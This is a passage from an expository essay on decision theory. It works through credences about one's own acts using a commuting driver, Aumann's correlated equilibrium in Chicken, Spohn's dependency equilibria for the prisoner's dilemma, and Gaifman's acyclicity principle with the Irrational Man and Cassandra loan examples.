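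Learning the values of her acts might also give the agent no evidence about the theories. Joyce gives the example of a device in the agent's brain that produces the lesion at the moment of choice in 20% of cases, whatever she prefers. She becomes increasingly confident that she will shoot, but the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2, so she should shoot.

The driver's case may be closer to this than it appears in the table. If she follows the arithmetic, she takes *a* whichever theory is true, as she did under Savage's rule, so her choice is not evidence for T1. Her credence that she will take *a* can rise to 1 while her credence in T1 stays at 0.5, and she can take *a* without regret. The dynamics in the table are appropriate only if her leaning towards *a* reveals something the arithmetic does not explain, such as a habit or taste she shares with other drivers.

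Otherwise the resting point is hard to justify as a belief about traffic. Her final credence of 6/11 in T1 comes entirely from the payoffs, because it is the value at which the two routes are equally good. Any starting credence between about 0.22 and 0.90 leads to it. Two engineers who started at 0.25 and 0.90 would therefore end up agreeing about the traffic without having seen any, and would differ only in how likely they thought they were to take *a*. If a clear run on *a* were worth 15 instead of 12, both would end at 0.6, even though the value of a clear run is no evidence of whether the road is clear.

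In other problems, the starting act credence matters too. Suppose the driver wants to join the crowd, so that *a* is worth 12 if T1 is true, *b* is worth 10 if T2 is true, and each is worth nothing otherwise. The routes are equally good when P(*a*) is 34/70, or about 0.49, but now leaning towards either route makes that route look better. If P(*a*) starts at 0.55, she becomes certain of *a*, which is then worth 9.82, and if it starts at 0.40, she becomes certain of *b*, which is then worth 8.89. Arntzenius recognises that an agent may end up at the worse of two resting points, and adds that an ideally rational person is always at a resting point that no other beats. But this would have the driver believe T1 partly because believing it makes her prospects look better, which is a poor reason for a belief about where other people are going.

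### Which route to take at the resting point

Suppose that the dynamics do apply and the driver has reached 43/70. She still has to turn one way or the other. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts, which Joyce attributes to William Harper, Paul Weirich and Sobel, excludes both routes. It would permit her to choose by using a chance device set to 43/70, provided that using the device gives her no evidence about the traffic.

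Arntzenius avoids the need for a device by changing what decision theory evaluates. He defines a "mixed decision" as the credences an agent has about her acts at the end of rational deliberation. He argues that people hardly ever have a suitable device, and that if the driver had one she would face a different problem, since every setting of it would be a further option. His theory requires her to end with a credence of 43/70 in *a* but does not evaluate the act she then performs. He admits that this is odd, and it also gives little help to someone approaching the junction. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

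Joyce thinks the agent may take either route, or toss a coin with any bias, because all of these have the same expected utility. She will regret taking *a* as soon as she has done it, but he argues that the value she assigned to *a* at the start already includes this regret, so treating it as a separate objection would count it twice. At the start she had a probability of 0.55 of settling on *a*, after which *a* would be worth 2.18 to her, and a probability of 0.45 of settling on *b*, after which *a* would be worth 10.67. The probability-weighted average of these values is 6, which is what *a* was worth before she settled on anything.

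Joyce also asks how likely a regret is to be *warranted*, meaning that it would survive knowledge of all the relevant facts. At the resting point, route *a* is wrong with probability 6/11, and she loses 10 if she takes it when it is wrong. Route *b* is wrong with probability 5/11, and the loss is then 12. The expected loss is 60/11 for either route. She knows that she will regret whichever route she takes, but she doesn't know whether that regret will be warranted.

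This is a good answer to the claim that foreseeable regret makes an act irrational, but it is harder to accept when the act is very strong evidence. If the theories' figures were 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, then once she had settled on a route, she would be 99.9% sure that it was jammed, and it would be worth about 0.01 to her. A coin known to be independent of the traffic would give her about an even chance of a clear road. Joyce sees no advantage in the coin, since both routes are already worth 60/11 at the resting point. He discusses a version of the shooting case with an equally strong correlation and holds that shooting is still permissible, because although people who shoot almost always miss, people who refrain almost always give up a shot that would have hit. He is right if the agent's uncertainty at the resting point is the right guide. Someone who expects the correlation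 to hold for her final choice too will reject that guide and use the coin.

Two other defences of causal decision theory are relevant to cases like these. In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. Fusco (2023), replying to a formal proof by the philosopher Adam Elga, emphasises that the agent's credences depend on her decision.

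### Predictions that track a decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues propose adding a node to the causal graph for the agent's *decision rule*, which specifies what she would do after each thing she might observe. They require any accurate prediction of her to depend on her rule and not on her act. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the choice and the prediction, so it replaces the vaguer "disposition".

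They introduce the rule partly to deal with a version of the problem with two transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone, and the agent's policy is to take it alone if and only if it is empty. If the predictor fills the box, she takes both, and if it leaves the box empty, she takes only that box. The prediction is wrong either way, just as every forecast about the contrarian driver was. In a graph, the prediction would depend on the act and the act on the prediction, but causal graphs don't allow such cycles.

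The cycle disappears if the predictor predicts what she *would* do on seeing the million. She would then take both boxes, so he leaves the second box empty. She sees this and takes only the empty box, but his prediction is still correct because it was about the other case. The contrarian driver becomes predictable in the same way. No published probability for her act can be right, but a forecaster can correctly publish her rule, which is to take *a* if the announced probability is at most 0.5 and *b* otherwise.

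This removes the inconsistency between a prediction and the act it describes, but the driver had a different problem. Suppose T1 and T2 give probabilities to rules for choosing routes. If she intervenes only on her act, she cuts it off from her rule and gets 6 and 5 again. Her credence about which rule she follows is still tied to her credences in the theories, and if she must also choose a rule, the same circularity arises for rules.

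*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced, has the agent choose the rule itself, as though she were choosing for everyone who follows it. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the rule she is choosing. The theory also favours cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, such as another program with the same source code. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn what would follow from such a choice, because it changes a procedure's output everywhere at once, which no ordinary experiment can do.

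If the driver reasoned this way and thought that most people in her position shared her rule, T1 and T2 would no longer describe something outside her control. By choosing a rule, she would be choosing how many of them take *a*, and so how crowded it is. She could not start with a credence of 0.5 in T1 and ask which route was better, because that credence would partly be a forecast of the rule she had yet to choose.

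## 1987: game models whose states record every player's choice

The driver could leave her own act out of her beliefs partly because nobody else on the road was thinking about her, but players in a game think about each other. Ann's result depends on what Bob does, and Bob chooses partly by predicting what Ann will do. Both may use game theory, a theory of how rational players act. If Ann is rational and knows it, the theory applies to her choice too.

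Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge and that each player can work out the game's rational solutions. Ann then knows that she won't perform any act outside those solutions. Rabinowicz, who credits the point to Levi, notes that such knowledge violates even the weak thesis, which forbids certainty about one's options.

The standard solution in game theory also involves a circle. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player does best given what the others do. Robert Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asks why anyone should play her part in one. Ann should play hers only if she expects Bob to play his, which he should do only if he expects her to play hers, and so on. Aumann calls this reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

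Kadane and Larkey had proposed in 1982 that each player should estimate what the others will do and choose the best reply. Levi explains in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium* (1997) that they considered Bob's rationality an empirical question for Ann, and that in their view no principle of rationality requires her to think he is rational. Aumann objected that they had ignored a rational player's need to consider the others' reasoning about her. He proposed giving every player probabilities for everything, including her own acts.

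### States that contain the acts

A state in Aumann's model specifies what every player does and knows. Each player has a prior, which is the probability she gives each state before she learns anything, and an information partition, which groups together the states she cannot tell apart. Aumann assumes that all players share the same prior, that each knows her own act, and that each is rational in every state. A player is rational in a state if, given her information, no other act would bring her a higher expected payoff with the other players' acts held fixed.

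He proves that the players' acts then form a correlated equilibrium. A chance device can produce one by picking a combination of acts and privately suggesting to each player her part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from her suggestion when the others follow theirs.

Aumann's example is the game of Chicken, in which Ann and Bob can each be cautious or bold. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell, and the fractions are the shared prior.

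| | Bob is cautious | Bob is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is cautious | 6, 6 (probability 1/3) | 2, 7 (probability 1/3) |
| Ann is bold | 7, 2 (probability 1/3) | 0, 0 (probability 0) |

If the device suggests caution to Ann, she knows she is in the top row, where Bob is equally likely to be cautious or bold. Caution is then worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 to her, and boldness would be worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If the device suggests boldness, she knows Bob is cautious, so boldness gives her 7 and caution would give her 6. She should follow the suggestion either way. The same holds for Bob, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

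Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one player is bold and the other cautious. In the third, each player is independently cautious with probability 2/3, which gives each about 4.67. No mixture of these three gives both players 5. Each player is also cautious with probability 2/3 in Aumann's equilibrium, but the device coordinates their choices so that they are never both bold.

Players in this model don't have to randomise. In Morgenstern's chase, for example, Holmes may know where he will get off the train. The probability of 1/2 for each station is then Moriarty's credence about Holmes's choice, so there is no need to explain why Holmes would toss a coin.

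### Whose probability is the 2/3?

Ann is cautious in two of the three states, so her prior probability of being cautious is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Levi objects in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that she is not allowed to have such a probability. If he is right, players cannot share a prior over combinations of their acts, and Aumann cannot derive correlated equilibrium this way. Rabinowicz, who is generally not worried by the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts, concedes that it may be a serious problem here.

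Aumann had anticipated part of this objection. He says that the model takes the view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose and so treats their choices as part of the state. Ann remains free to do as she likes, but she has to adopt the observer's view for a while to work out what Bob expects, because he doesn't know which suggestion she received. Suppose she is told to be cautious. If Bob was told the same, he thinks she is equally likely to be cautious or bold. If he was told to be bold, he is sure she is cautious. She can't work this out by considering only the suggestion she received.

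This explains why Ann needs the 2/3, but the figure is still her own prior, and Aumann's theorem uses it as hers. A better reply to Levi is that she has this prior before the device gives its signal, when she is not yet choosing, and Levi allows people to predict choices they are not yet making. But the difficulty then arises at the moment of choice, because Aumann also assumes that each player knows her own act. When the model tests whether Ann's caution is rational, she already gives it a probability of 1.

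Aumann asks how a player's own choice could help her guess what others will do, and answers that she is relying on the information that led her to the choice. In Chicken that information is the suggestion, so the model can be written without act credences. The states can record which suggestions the device makes, and Ann can have a probability of 2/3 for *hearing* "be cautious" without having any probability for obeying. As long as she expects Bob to obey, her expected payoffs after hearing it are still 4 for obeying and 3.5 for disobeying. Aumann's original definition from 1974 had this form, since it assigned probabilities to the outcomes of a chance device and let players do anything once they had information about the outcome. He shows that both definitions yield the same equilibria.

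The substitution needs a suggestion distinct from the act, and most games have no device to supply one. Aumann allows that part of a player's information comes from reasoning about how others reason, and that this part is hard to separate from what she learns from outside. If Ann's only information is that her reasoning so far favours caution, that information is already close to a forecast of her own act.

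The driver has no device either, and she fails Aumann's test. Her two theories and two routes give four states, with a probability of 0.45 for T1 and *a*, 0.05 for T1 and *b*, 0.1 for T2 and *a*, and 0.4 for T2 and *b*. As before, knowing which route she takes makes the other one look better, so she is irrational in all four states. To pass the test while giving the two theories equal probability, she must either take *a* in every state or take it in a pattern that makes her choice of *a* evidence that *a* is *clear*, as it would be if drivers listened to traffic reports and acted on them. Aumann writes that his model avoids "troubling circular reasoning", but in her case it does so by excluding her combination of beliefs.

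Aumann claimed that correlated equilibrium follows unavoidably from Bayesian rationality. Frahm (2016) denies this in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*. Nau and McCardle (1990) support Aumann's conclusion in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, but they start instead from an extension of the principle that rational people leave no opportunities for arbitrage, meaning riskless profit at their expense.

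### Identical players in a prisoner's dilemma

Correlated equilibrium does not allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs below, Ann gains 1 by defecting whatever Bob does, so no suggestion or other information about him could make cooperation rational in Aumann's sense.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

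Suppose that Ann and Bob are identical as well as rational, so that any reasoning that leads one of them to an act will lead the other to the same act. Ann can then expect either that both will cooperate, which gives her 2, or that both will defect, which gives her 1, so it seems that she should cooperate. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) quotes Douglas Hofstadter's version of this argument, whose central claim is that all rational players will choose alike.

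This argument led Gilboa, in *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (written in 1993 and printed in 1999), to suspect an inconsistency in standard formulations of knowledge and decision. One way to see the problem is to put the identical players into Aumann's model, which then needs only two states, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. To test whether Ann is rational when both cooperate, Aumann's definition compares the 2 she receives with the 3 she would receive if she defected and Bob still cooperated, and so favours defection. But no state contains that combination, and Ann knows that it never happens. Given what she knows, she can compare the 2 only with the 1 she would receive if both defected, and that comparison favours cooperation.

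Letting Ann know her own choice adds another problem. In the state where both players defect, she knows that she defects, so the statement "if I cooperate, I get 2" has a condition she knows is false. Under the elementary-logic meaning of "if", every statement with a false condition is true, including "if I cooperate, I get a million", so she could not use such statements to compare her acts.

Aumann's model assumes such knowledge, and Gilboa advised against doing so. Hájek lists Gilboa with Spohn and Levi as a defender of the ban on act credences, although Gilboa's advice is closer to the weak thesis. Following it would deal with the empty "if" statements, since Ann could then treat both of her acts as possible. It still wouldn't settle whether she should hold Bob's act fixed when she compares them.

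### Beliefs about the other players only

The usual repair is to give each player probabilities for the *other* players' acts and none for her own. Rabinowicz, drawing on the philosopher Frederic Schick, describes a matching change to the rationality assumption. Under common belief in rationality, each player believes that everyone is rational, herself included. Under mutual belief, each player need only believe that everyone *else* is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. Ann then believes that Bob thinks she is rational, but she need not agree with him. Rabinowicz considers this sufficient for games in which everyone moves once. In longer games, a player may also have to predict her own later moves.

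The repair makes game theory less informative. Let *q* be Ann's credence that Bob will be cautious in Chicken. Her expected payoff is 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from caution and 7*q* from boldness, so caution is better if *q* is below 2/3 and boldness if it is above. Each act is therefore rational for Ann under some belief about Bob, and the same is true for Bob, so mutual belief in rationality rules out none of their choices. Kadane and Larkey would accept this and tell Ann to study Bob. Aumann wanted a sharper answer and got it by assuming a shared prior.

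He also showed why it matters that the players share a prior. In his example, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the first player gains 1 if both play carefully. If their priors differ, each may think she has a two-thirds chance of winning 9 and a one-third chance of losing 9. Both then expect to gain 3, even though their gains must add up to zero.

The repair also excludes any correlation between Ann's act and Bob's, which is a more serious problem for the identical players. If *q* is now her credence that Bob will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Defecting is always better by 1 because *q* is the same in both. To express the belief that Bob will probably do as she does, Ann needs two probabilities, *r* that he cooperates given that she does and *t* that he cooperates given that she defects.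 Cooperating is then worth 2*r* and defecting 1 + 2*t*, so cooperating is better if *r* exceeds *t* by more than 1/2. The repair sets *r* equal to *t* before Ann has considered anything about Bob.

Hammond (2008) studies games with many identical players in which some act as if others' willingness to conform to a rule depended on their own, even though they don't believe there is a causal link. Such players can sustain cooperation, but he notes that "standard game theory excludes this". A causal decision theorist will reply that the correlation should not affect Ann's choice anyway, since she cannot influence Bob. That may well be right, but it needs an argument, and leaving the correlation out of the model doesn't provide one.

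### Dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) restores the correlation. He had the idea about 24 years earlier but set it aside because he doubted it made sense. He returned to it because he found it unacceptable that game theory counts defection as the only rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma, even when players repeat the game a fixed number of times.

A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the combinations of acts. Every act with a positive probability must have the highest expected payoff for the player who performs it, calculated from the other player's probabilities *given that act*. This is the rule of evidential decision theory, applied to both players at once. So if Ann might do either of two things, both must have the same expected payoff.

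In one such equilibrium for the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed combinations has probability 1/8. Among eight pairs of players in these proportions, four Anns cooperate. Three of them meet a cooperating Bob and get 2 each, and the fourth gets 0, so they average 6/4 = 1.5. Of the four Anns who defect, one gets 3 and the other three get 1 each, so they also average 1.5. The same holds for the Bobs, so the condition is satisfied.

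The same distribution fails Aumann's condition. If Ann has received a suggestion to cooperate, she thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability 3/4. If that probability stays fixed, defecting would give her 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5, which is more than the 1.5 she expects from cooperating. Aumann treats the 3/4 as part of Ann's information, so it stays the same whichever act she considers, whereas for Spohn it falls to 1/4 if she defects.

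This equilibrium belongs to a family, with one member for each probability of cooperating.

| Probability that each player cooperates | Probability that the other cooperates, if she does | Probability that the other cooperates, if she defects | Value of either act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.8 |

In each row, her cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by exactly 1/2, just enough to offset the advantage of defecting. The family ranges from certain joint defection, worth 1, to certain joint cooperation, worth 2. If both players are certain to cooperate, a probability given defection is undefined, so Spohn defines it as the limit over distributions that give every combination a nonzero probability and approach certain cooperation.

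Joint cooperation is at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium of this game. Joint caution in Chicken is also a dependency equilibrium and gives each player 6, while a correlated equilibrium can give both players at most 5.25 each. But joint defection remains an equilibrium, so under this concept cooperation can be rational for Ann but is not required. Spohn objects similarly to the "mirror principle", the claim that people in the same decision situation act alike. Joint defection also satisfies that principle, which is hard to apply to players whose situations differ.

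Although Spohn is the leading opponent of act credences, his equilibrium gives every act a probability. He says Ann's probability of cooperating represents what *others* believe about her. To compare her acts, she needs only the 3/4 and the 1/4, which are probabilities for Bob's acts. But if she knows the whole distribution, she also knows the corresponding figures for her own act given his. Unless she ignores those figures, Rabinowicz's two equations give her a credence about her own act, because their only solution is that each player cooperates with probability 1/2.

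### The decision as part of the model

Spohn concedes that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense". The players choose separately, so neither act can cause the other, and each could depend on the other only through a causal loop. He replies by appealing to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two events may point to a common cause. A person's act results from her decision situation, which is her beliefs, desires and intentions when she chooses. If something earlier shaped both players' decision situations, their acts can be correlated without either influencing the other.

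An ordinary decision model cannot include this cause, because it represents Ann's decision situation from her point of view and doesn't include that situation among the things she has beliefs about. Spohn therefore proposes "reflexive" models, in which the agent's decision situation is itself an item with causes and effects. Ann can then distinguish her decision from the act that follows it, and can consider what her decision situation causes besides the act. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) develops the idea. Spohn thinks reflexive models also justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem on causal grounds.

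The reflexive model would also suit the driver's case, since the habits she shares with other drivers could be a common cause of her decision and theirs. But her original figures are not in equilibrium, because *b* has a probability of 0.45 even though, given her act, *a* is worth 2.18 and *b* only 1.11. If drivers reasoned as Spohn describes, her theories would have to change until *b* was as good as *a* or nobody took it.

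Later work has made the concept more precise. *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, drops only the assumption that players' choices are probabilistically independent and still treats them as causally independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), draws on Spohn for its "embedded equilibria" between learning agents that predict their own actions.

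The account is weakest on what Ann can do about the common cause once it has operated. Spohn says the players are free to maintain the "entanglement" between their decisions, in which case they can cooperate, or to break it, in which case they defect. He compares this with a proposal by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in which players first commit to cooperate and an outside mechanism penalises anyone who breaks the commitment. Spohn hopes to do without the penalty. But if Ann can break the entanglement while Bob still cooperates, she gains 1 by doing so, and the usual argument for defecting applies again. If breaking it would also change what Bob does, it is hard to see how their choices can be causally independent.

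## 1999: Gaifman requires choices to be independent of the given world

Spohn and Levi would not let the driver assign a probability to her own act. Gaifman would, provided that the probability is independent of everything her choice does not affect. She may think that she will probably take *a* and that *a* is probably jammed, but she may not treat either opinion as evidence for the other. Gaifman, a logician, reached this condition by comparing decisions with paradoxes about truth.

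### A bonus for acting irrationally

In a puzzle that Gaifman calls the Irrational Man, Mr. Z offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam may take the left-hand box or both boxes. Z then promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam trusts Z completely and believes that Z reasons perfectly.

Adam should take both boxes if there is no promise. The promise makes taking one box look like the irrational act that earns the bonus. But if he takes one box because he expects $110, he is acting rationally, so he gets no bonus and would have done better with both. If he instead takes both because that now seems irrational and he expects $120, he is again acting rationally and gets no bonus. Whichever he chooses, the other choice then looks better.

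The puzzle resembles the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Logicians can try to escape by classifying it as neither true nor false, but then it is not true, which is what it states, and the contradiction returns. Adam's escape fails in the same way if he concludes that nothing he does can earn the bonus and decides to take both boxes for the $20. Taking one box would then be irrational, so it seems that it would earn the bonus. Tossing a coin does not help either. If he tosses it because he cannot tell which choice is better, he acts rationally, so he gets no bonus and only $15 on average.

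Gaifman argues that the Liar sentence has no truth conditions, because any attempt to work out whether it is true leads back to the same question. He also argues that Z's promise cannot serve as a reason, so Adam should ignore it and take the $20. Unlike the Liar, the promise has a clear meaning, because an onlooker can check whether Adam acted irrationally. If Adam took one box on a whim, Z would owe him $100. But Adam cannot use the promise while he is deciding rationally.

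Koons (1992), in the *Introduction* to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, describes a version adapted from an earlier example of Gaifman's, with an empty box, a box containing $100 and a bonus of $1,000. He concludes that taking the empty box is irrational if and only if it is not irrational. Gaifman denies that his own version is contradictory. He argues that a contradiction would arise only if Adam could reason his way to the bonus, which Adam cannot do.

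Gaifman also considers a case with no threat of contradiction. If Z offers the $100 for acting *rationally*, Adam takes both boxes and gets $120. But he should not pay a locksmith $11 to open the second box, because spending $11 to gain $10 is irrational and would cost him the bonus. The bonus gives him no extra reason to do anything, even though he can expect to receive it.

### Cassandra's forecast about Eve

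The driver's case, which involves no bonus, is closer to Gaifman's story about a loan. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who has a good record of predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve that Clive will probably break his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve hears about this prediction.

| Result of lending | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
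|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Eve loses the money | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Refusing is worth 0. Lending is worth 8.9 on Eve's own probabilities and −3.3 on Cassandra's. Eve averages the two sets of probabilities, giving Cassandra's a weight *w* that depends on her record, so lending is worth

8.9 × (1 − *w*) − 3.3 × *w* = 8.9 − 12.2*w*,

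which is positive when *w* is below about 0.73.

Cassandra's weight starts at 0.8, so lending is worth −0.86 and Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's forecast about Eve wrong. Cassandra's weight would then fall to, say, 0.7, where lending is worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would make the forecast right and push the weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse.

The same circle arises without this way of averaging. Suppose Eve takes advice from anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her heart, which favours lending. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses to lend, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, which is below the threshold, so Eve should have followed her heart and lent. If Eve lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89%, so she should have taken Cassandra's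 advice and refused.

As with the driver, Eve's choice does not change the fact that matters, only what she knows about Cassandra's skill. Gaifman argues that she cannot use an expert's advice to guide a choice and also use that choice to assess the expert. She should therefore leave the forecast about herself out of her deliberation, keep the weight at 0.8 and refuse. She can count the forecast's failure against Cassandra later.

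Gaifman applies the same rule when a forecast supports itself. Suppose a different adviser, Jonah, gives Eve the same warning about Clive but predicts that she will take his advice. If Jonah's weight starts at 0.7, lending is worth 0.36. Refusing would confirm his forecast and might raise his weight to 0.75, at which lending is worth −0.25. Eve could then refuse without regret, but she could also lend without regret, since lending would contradict his forecast and lower his weight below 0.7. Gaifman would have her ignore the forecast about herself, so she should lend.

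### Reasons that refer to the choosing

Gaifman generalises from these cases to what he calls the acyclicity principle. Under this principle, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options, but not in any essential way to her choosing among them. He distinguishes making something true from choosing to make it true. If Z offers Adam $100 for raising his hand, Adam has a reason to raise it. But if Z offers the $100 for *choosing* to raise it, Adam can only raise his hand and try to convince Z that he meant to, because he cannot form an intention just for the sake of having it.

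The principle has an exception for signalling, in which the agent wants her choice to affect what someone else believes. A person may drive to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, because she wants the friend to know that she chose to come. Signalling can also let Adam get the bonus for irrationality. If he learns of Z's plan without Z knowing, he can take one box to make Z think him irrational. This would not work if Z knew everything.

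Gaifman concludes that a probability for one's own choice cannot be among one's reasons for choosing, because it refers to the choosing. Spohn's rule against probabilities for present acts and Levi's rule against foreknowledge of them both follow from this, without any appeal to bets.

The philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis thinks that the principle does not block an ancient puzzle, which Spalding (2025) retells in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox*. A crocodile has seized a baby and promises to return it if the parents correctly guess whether it will. If they guess that the crocodile will eat the baby, it can neither eat nor return the baby without breaking its word. According to Gerogiorgakis, the parents have no settled answer to which guess is rational. But their reasons concern what the crocodile will do, not their own choice, and the trouble comes from a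 promise that the crocodile cannot keep if they guess that it will eat the baby. The example therefore shows that obeying the principle does not guarantee a stable answer, but not that an agent may use her own choice as a reason.

### Independence as a condition on the prior

To apply the principle to probabilities, Gaifman distinguishes choice events, in which the agent performs one of her options, from given-world events, which she judges her choice has no bearing on. He requires her prior, the probabilities she starts with, to make the two kinds independent: if X is a choice event and Y a given-world event, P(Y|X) = P(Y).

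It may seem enough to forbid her to use a probability for X directly. He shows why it is not with the inequality that put the driver's probability of taking *a* at 0.39 or more. In general, P(Y) is at most P(X) + P(Y|not X), so

P(X) ≥ P(Y) − P(Y|not X).

If choosing X would make Y more probable, the right-hand side is above zero, so her opinion about Y rules out some low probabilities for her own choice. If choosing X would make Y less probable, the same argument with "not X" in place of X rules out some high probabilities for X.

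The driver can infer very little from the inequality if the dependence is slight. If *b* had lowered her credence in T1 only from 0.5 to 0.49, she could have inferred only that P(*a*) is at least 0.01. But if she also knows P(T1|*a*), she can again work out P(*a*) exactly, however slight the dependence.

To satisfy Gaifman's condition, she has to change her prior so that *a* is independent of which theory is true. She can keep her even split between the theories and her probability of 0.55 for *a*.

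| Combination | Original probability | Probability under the condition |
|---|---|---|
| T1 is true and she takes *a* | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| T1 is true and she takes *b* | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| T2 is true and she takes *a* | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| T2 is true and she takes *b* | 0.40 | 0.225 |

Both theories now assign her own act a probability of 0.55, while their probabilities for other drivers stay at 0.9 and 0.2. Route *a* is worth 6 and the other route 5, whichever she is inclined to take, so she takes *a* and does not regret it before she meets the traffic.

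Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, describe Gaifman as arguing that classical decision theory should bar act credences because they are circular. That fits his acyclicity principle, but his condition on the prior is more lenient. He calls probabilities for choices harmless as long as their values do not affect the deliberation. The driver could change her 0.55 to 0.9 under both theories without affecting her deliberation. She also keeps her credence in T1 while she chooses, which Spohn's ban would not allow.

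### Coins, impulses and a faster friend

People seem to use forecasts of their own choices, and Gaifman explains several cases by asking when the person made the choice. When someone decides to toss a coin, her choice is to toss it. How the coin lands is an ordinary event, so she can give heads a probability of 1/2, as anyone else can. The same explanation covers Hájek's example of a driver who tosses a coin to settle which of two equally good routes to take.

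Gaifman treats impulse in the same way. A person who acts on her feelings has made one choice, to trust them, and can then estimate what she will do. Someone who wonders how likely he is to accept a job offer has in effect handed the decision to a partner whose habits he knows. A person who can tell the sex of a chick at a glance makes one decision, to rely on that ability, rather than a new one for each chick.

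This gives the driver a good reason to deliberate. Suppose 0.9 and 0.2 are the probabilities that her *feelings* will favour *a* if T1 or T2 is true. She can then evaluate going by feel as a separate option. It pays 10 if T1 is true and her feelings pick *b*, 12 if T2 is true and they pick *a*, and otherwise nothing, so it is worth

0.05 × 10 + 0.10 × 12 = 1.7.

Tossing a fair coin is worth 5.5, and deliberately taking *a* is worth 6. If she followed her feelings, she would usually end up in the same jam as everyone else. Deliberating lets her avoid this correlation with other people's choices.

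But she must be able to tell whether she is deliberating or following a habit. Gaifman admits that the line between deliberation and intuition is often hopelessly blurred, and says that a theorist may draw it, even arbitrarily, to keep the account coherent. An arbitrary line is harder to accept when it determines whether her turn onto *a* is worth 6 or is part of a policy worth 1.7. If she is only using the arithmetic as an excuse to follow her habit, the lower figure is correct.

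In Gaifman's last case, he has settled on his preferences and estimates and is slowly working out which option has the higher value. A friend who knows them all and computes faster tells him that he will choose A. He may take her word and choose A, since he has already chosen to take whichever option the calculation favours, and her forecast only saves him some work. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) draw a similar distinction in tennis umpiring, where a second system can save time if its ruling replaces the official one, but not if it merely predicts that ruling.

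The friend's reasons therefore matter more than her words. The driver can rely on the prediction "You'll take *a*" if the friend makes it because 6 is more than 5. If the friend makes it because most people take *a*, it gives information about traffic, and the driver can use the statistics about other people but not the prediction of the driver's own choice.

### An exception to a sound induction

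The condition restricts how Eve can use Cassandra's track record. Ordinarily, the more often a forecaster has been right, the more one expects her to be right again. Eve must apply this rule to Cassandra's forecast about Clive but not to the one about Eve herself, whereas a neighbour with the same information about Cassandra would apply it to both. Gaifman acknowledges that treating the two forecasts differently is far from a trivial constraint on Eve's prior.

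The exception has an odd result if Clive asks again that evening on the same terms. Eve's earlier refusal is now a past choice, which Gaifman lets her use as evidence. The refusal has lowered Cassandra's weight to 0.7, so Eve lends him the money. Since the morning she has learned only that she refused, which she could have foreseen.

Cassandra's forecast may also be informative before Eve acts on it. If Eve always reasons as Gaifman advises, she refuses whenever the weight is 0.8. A psychologist who deserved that weight would probably know this and would not have predicted that Eve would lend, so the forecast is a sign that Cassandra is less skilled than her record suggests. Gaifman allows Eve to find the forecast strange and to think less of Cassandra for it. But he does not let Eve reason that the forecast must be wrong because she is going to refuse, even though her refusal seems to be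 the most direct evidence she has.

### Similar people and separate coins

The condition also prevents the driver from learning about her neighbour by considering her own choice. With her original probabilities, supposing that she takes *a* raises the probability that he does from 0.55 to 0.77, but under the condition it stays at 0.55. If the neighbour follows the same rule, he makes his own act independent of the traffic and treats hers as evidence. The two therefore cannot share a prior the way Aumann's players do, although they have the same information about the town.

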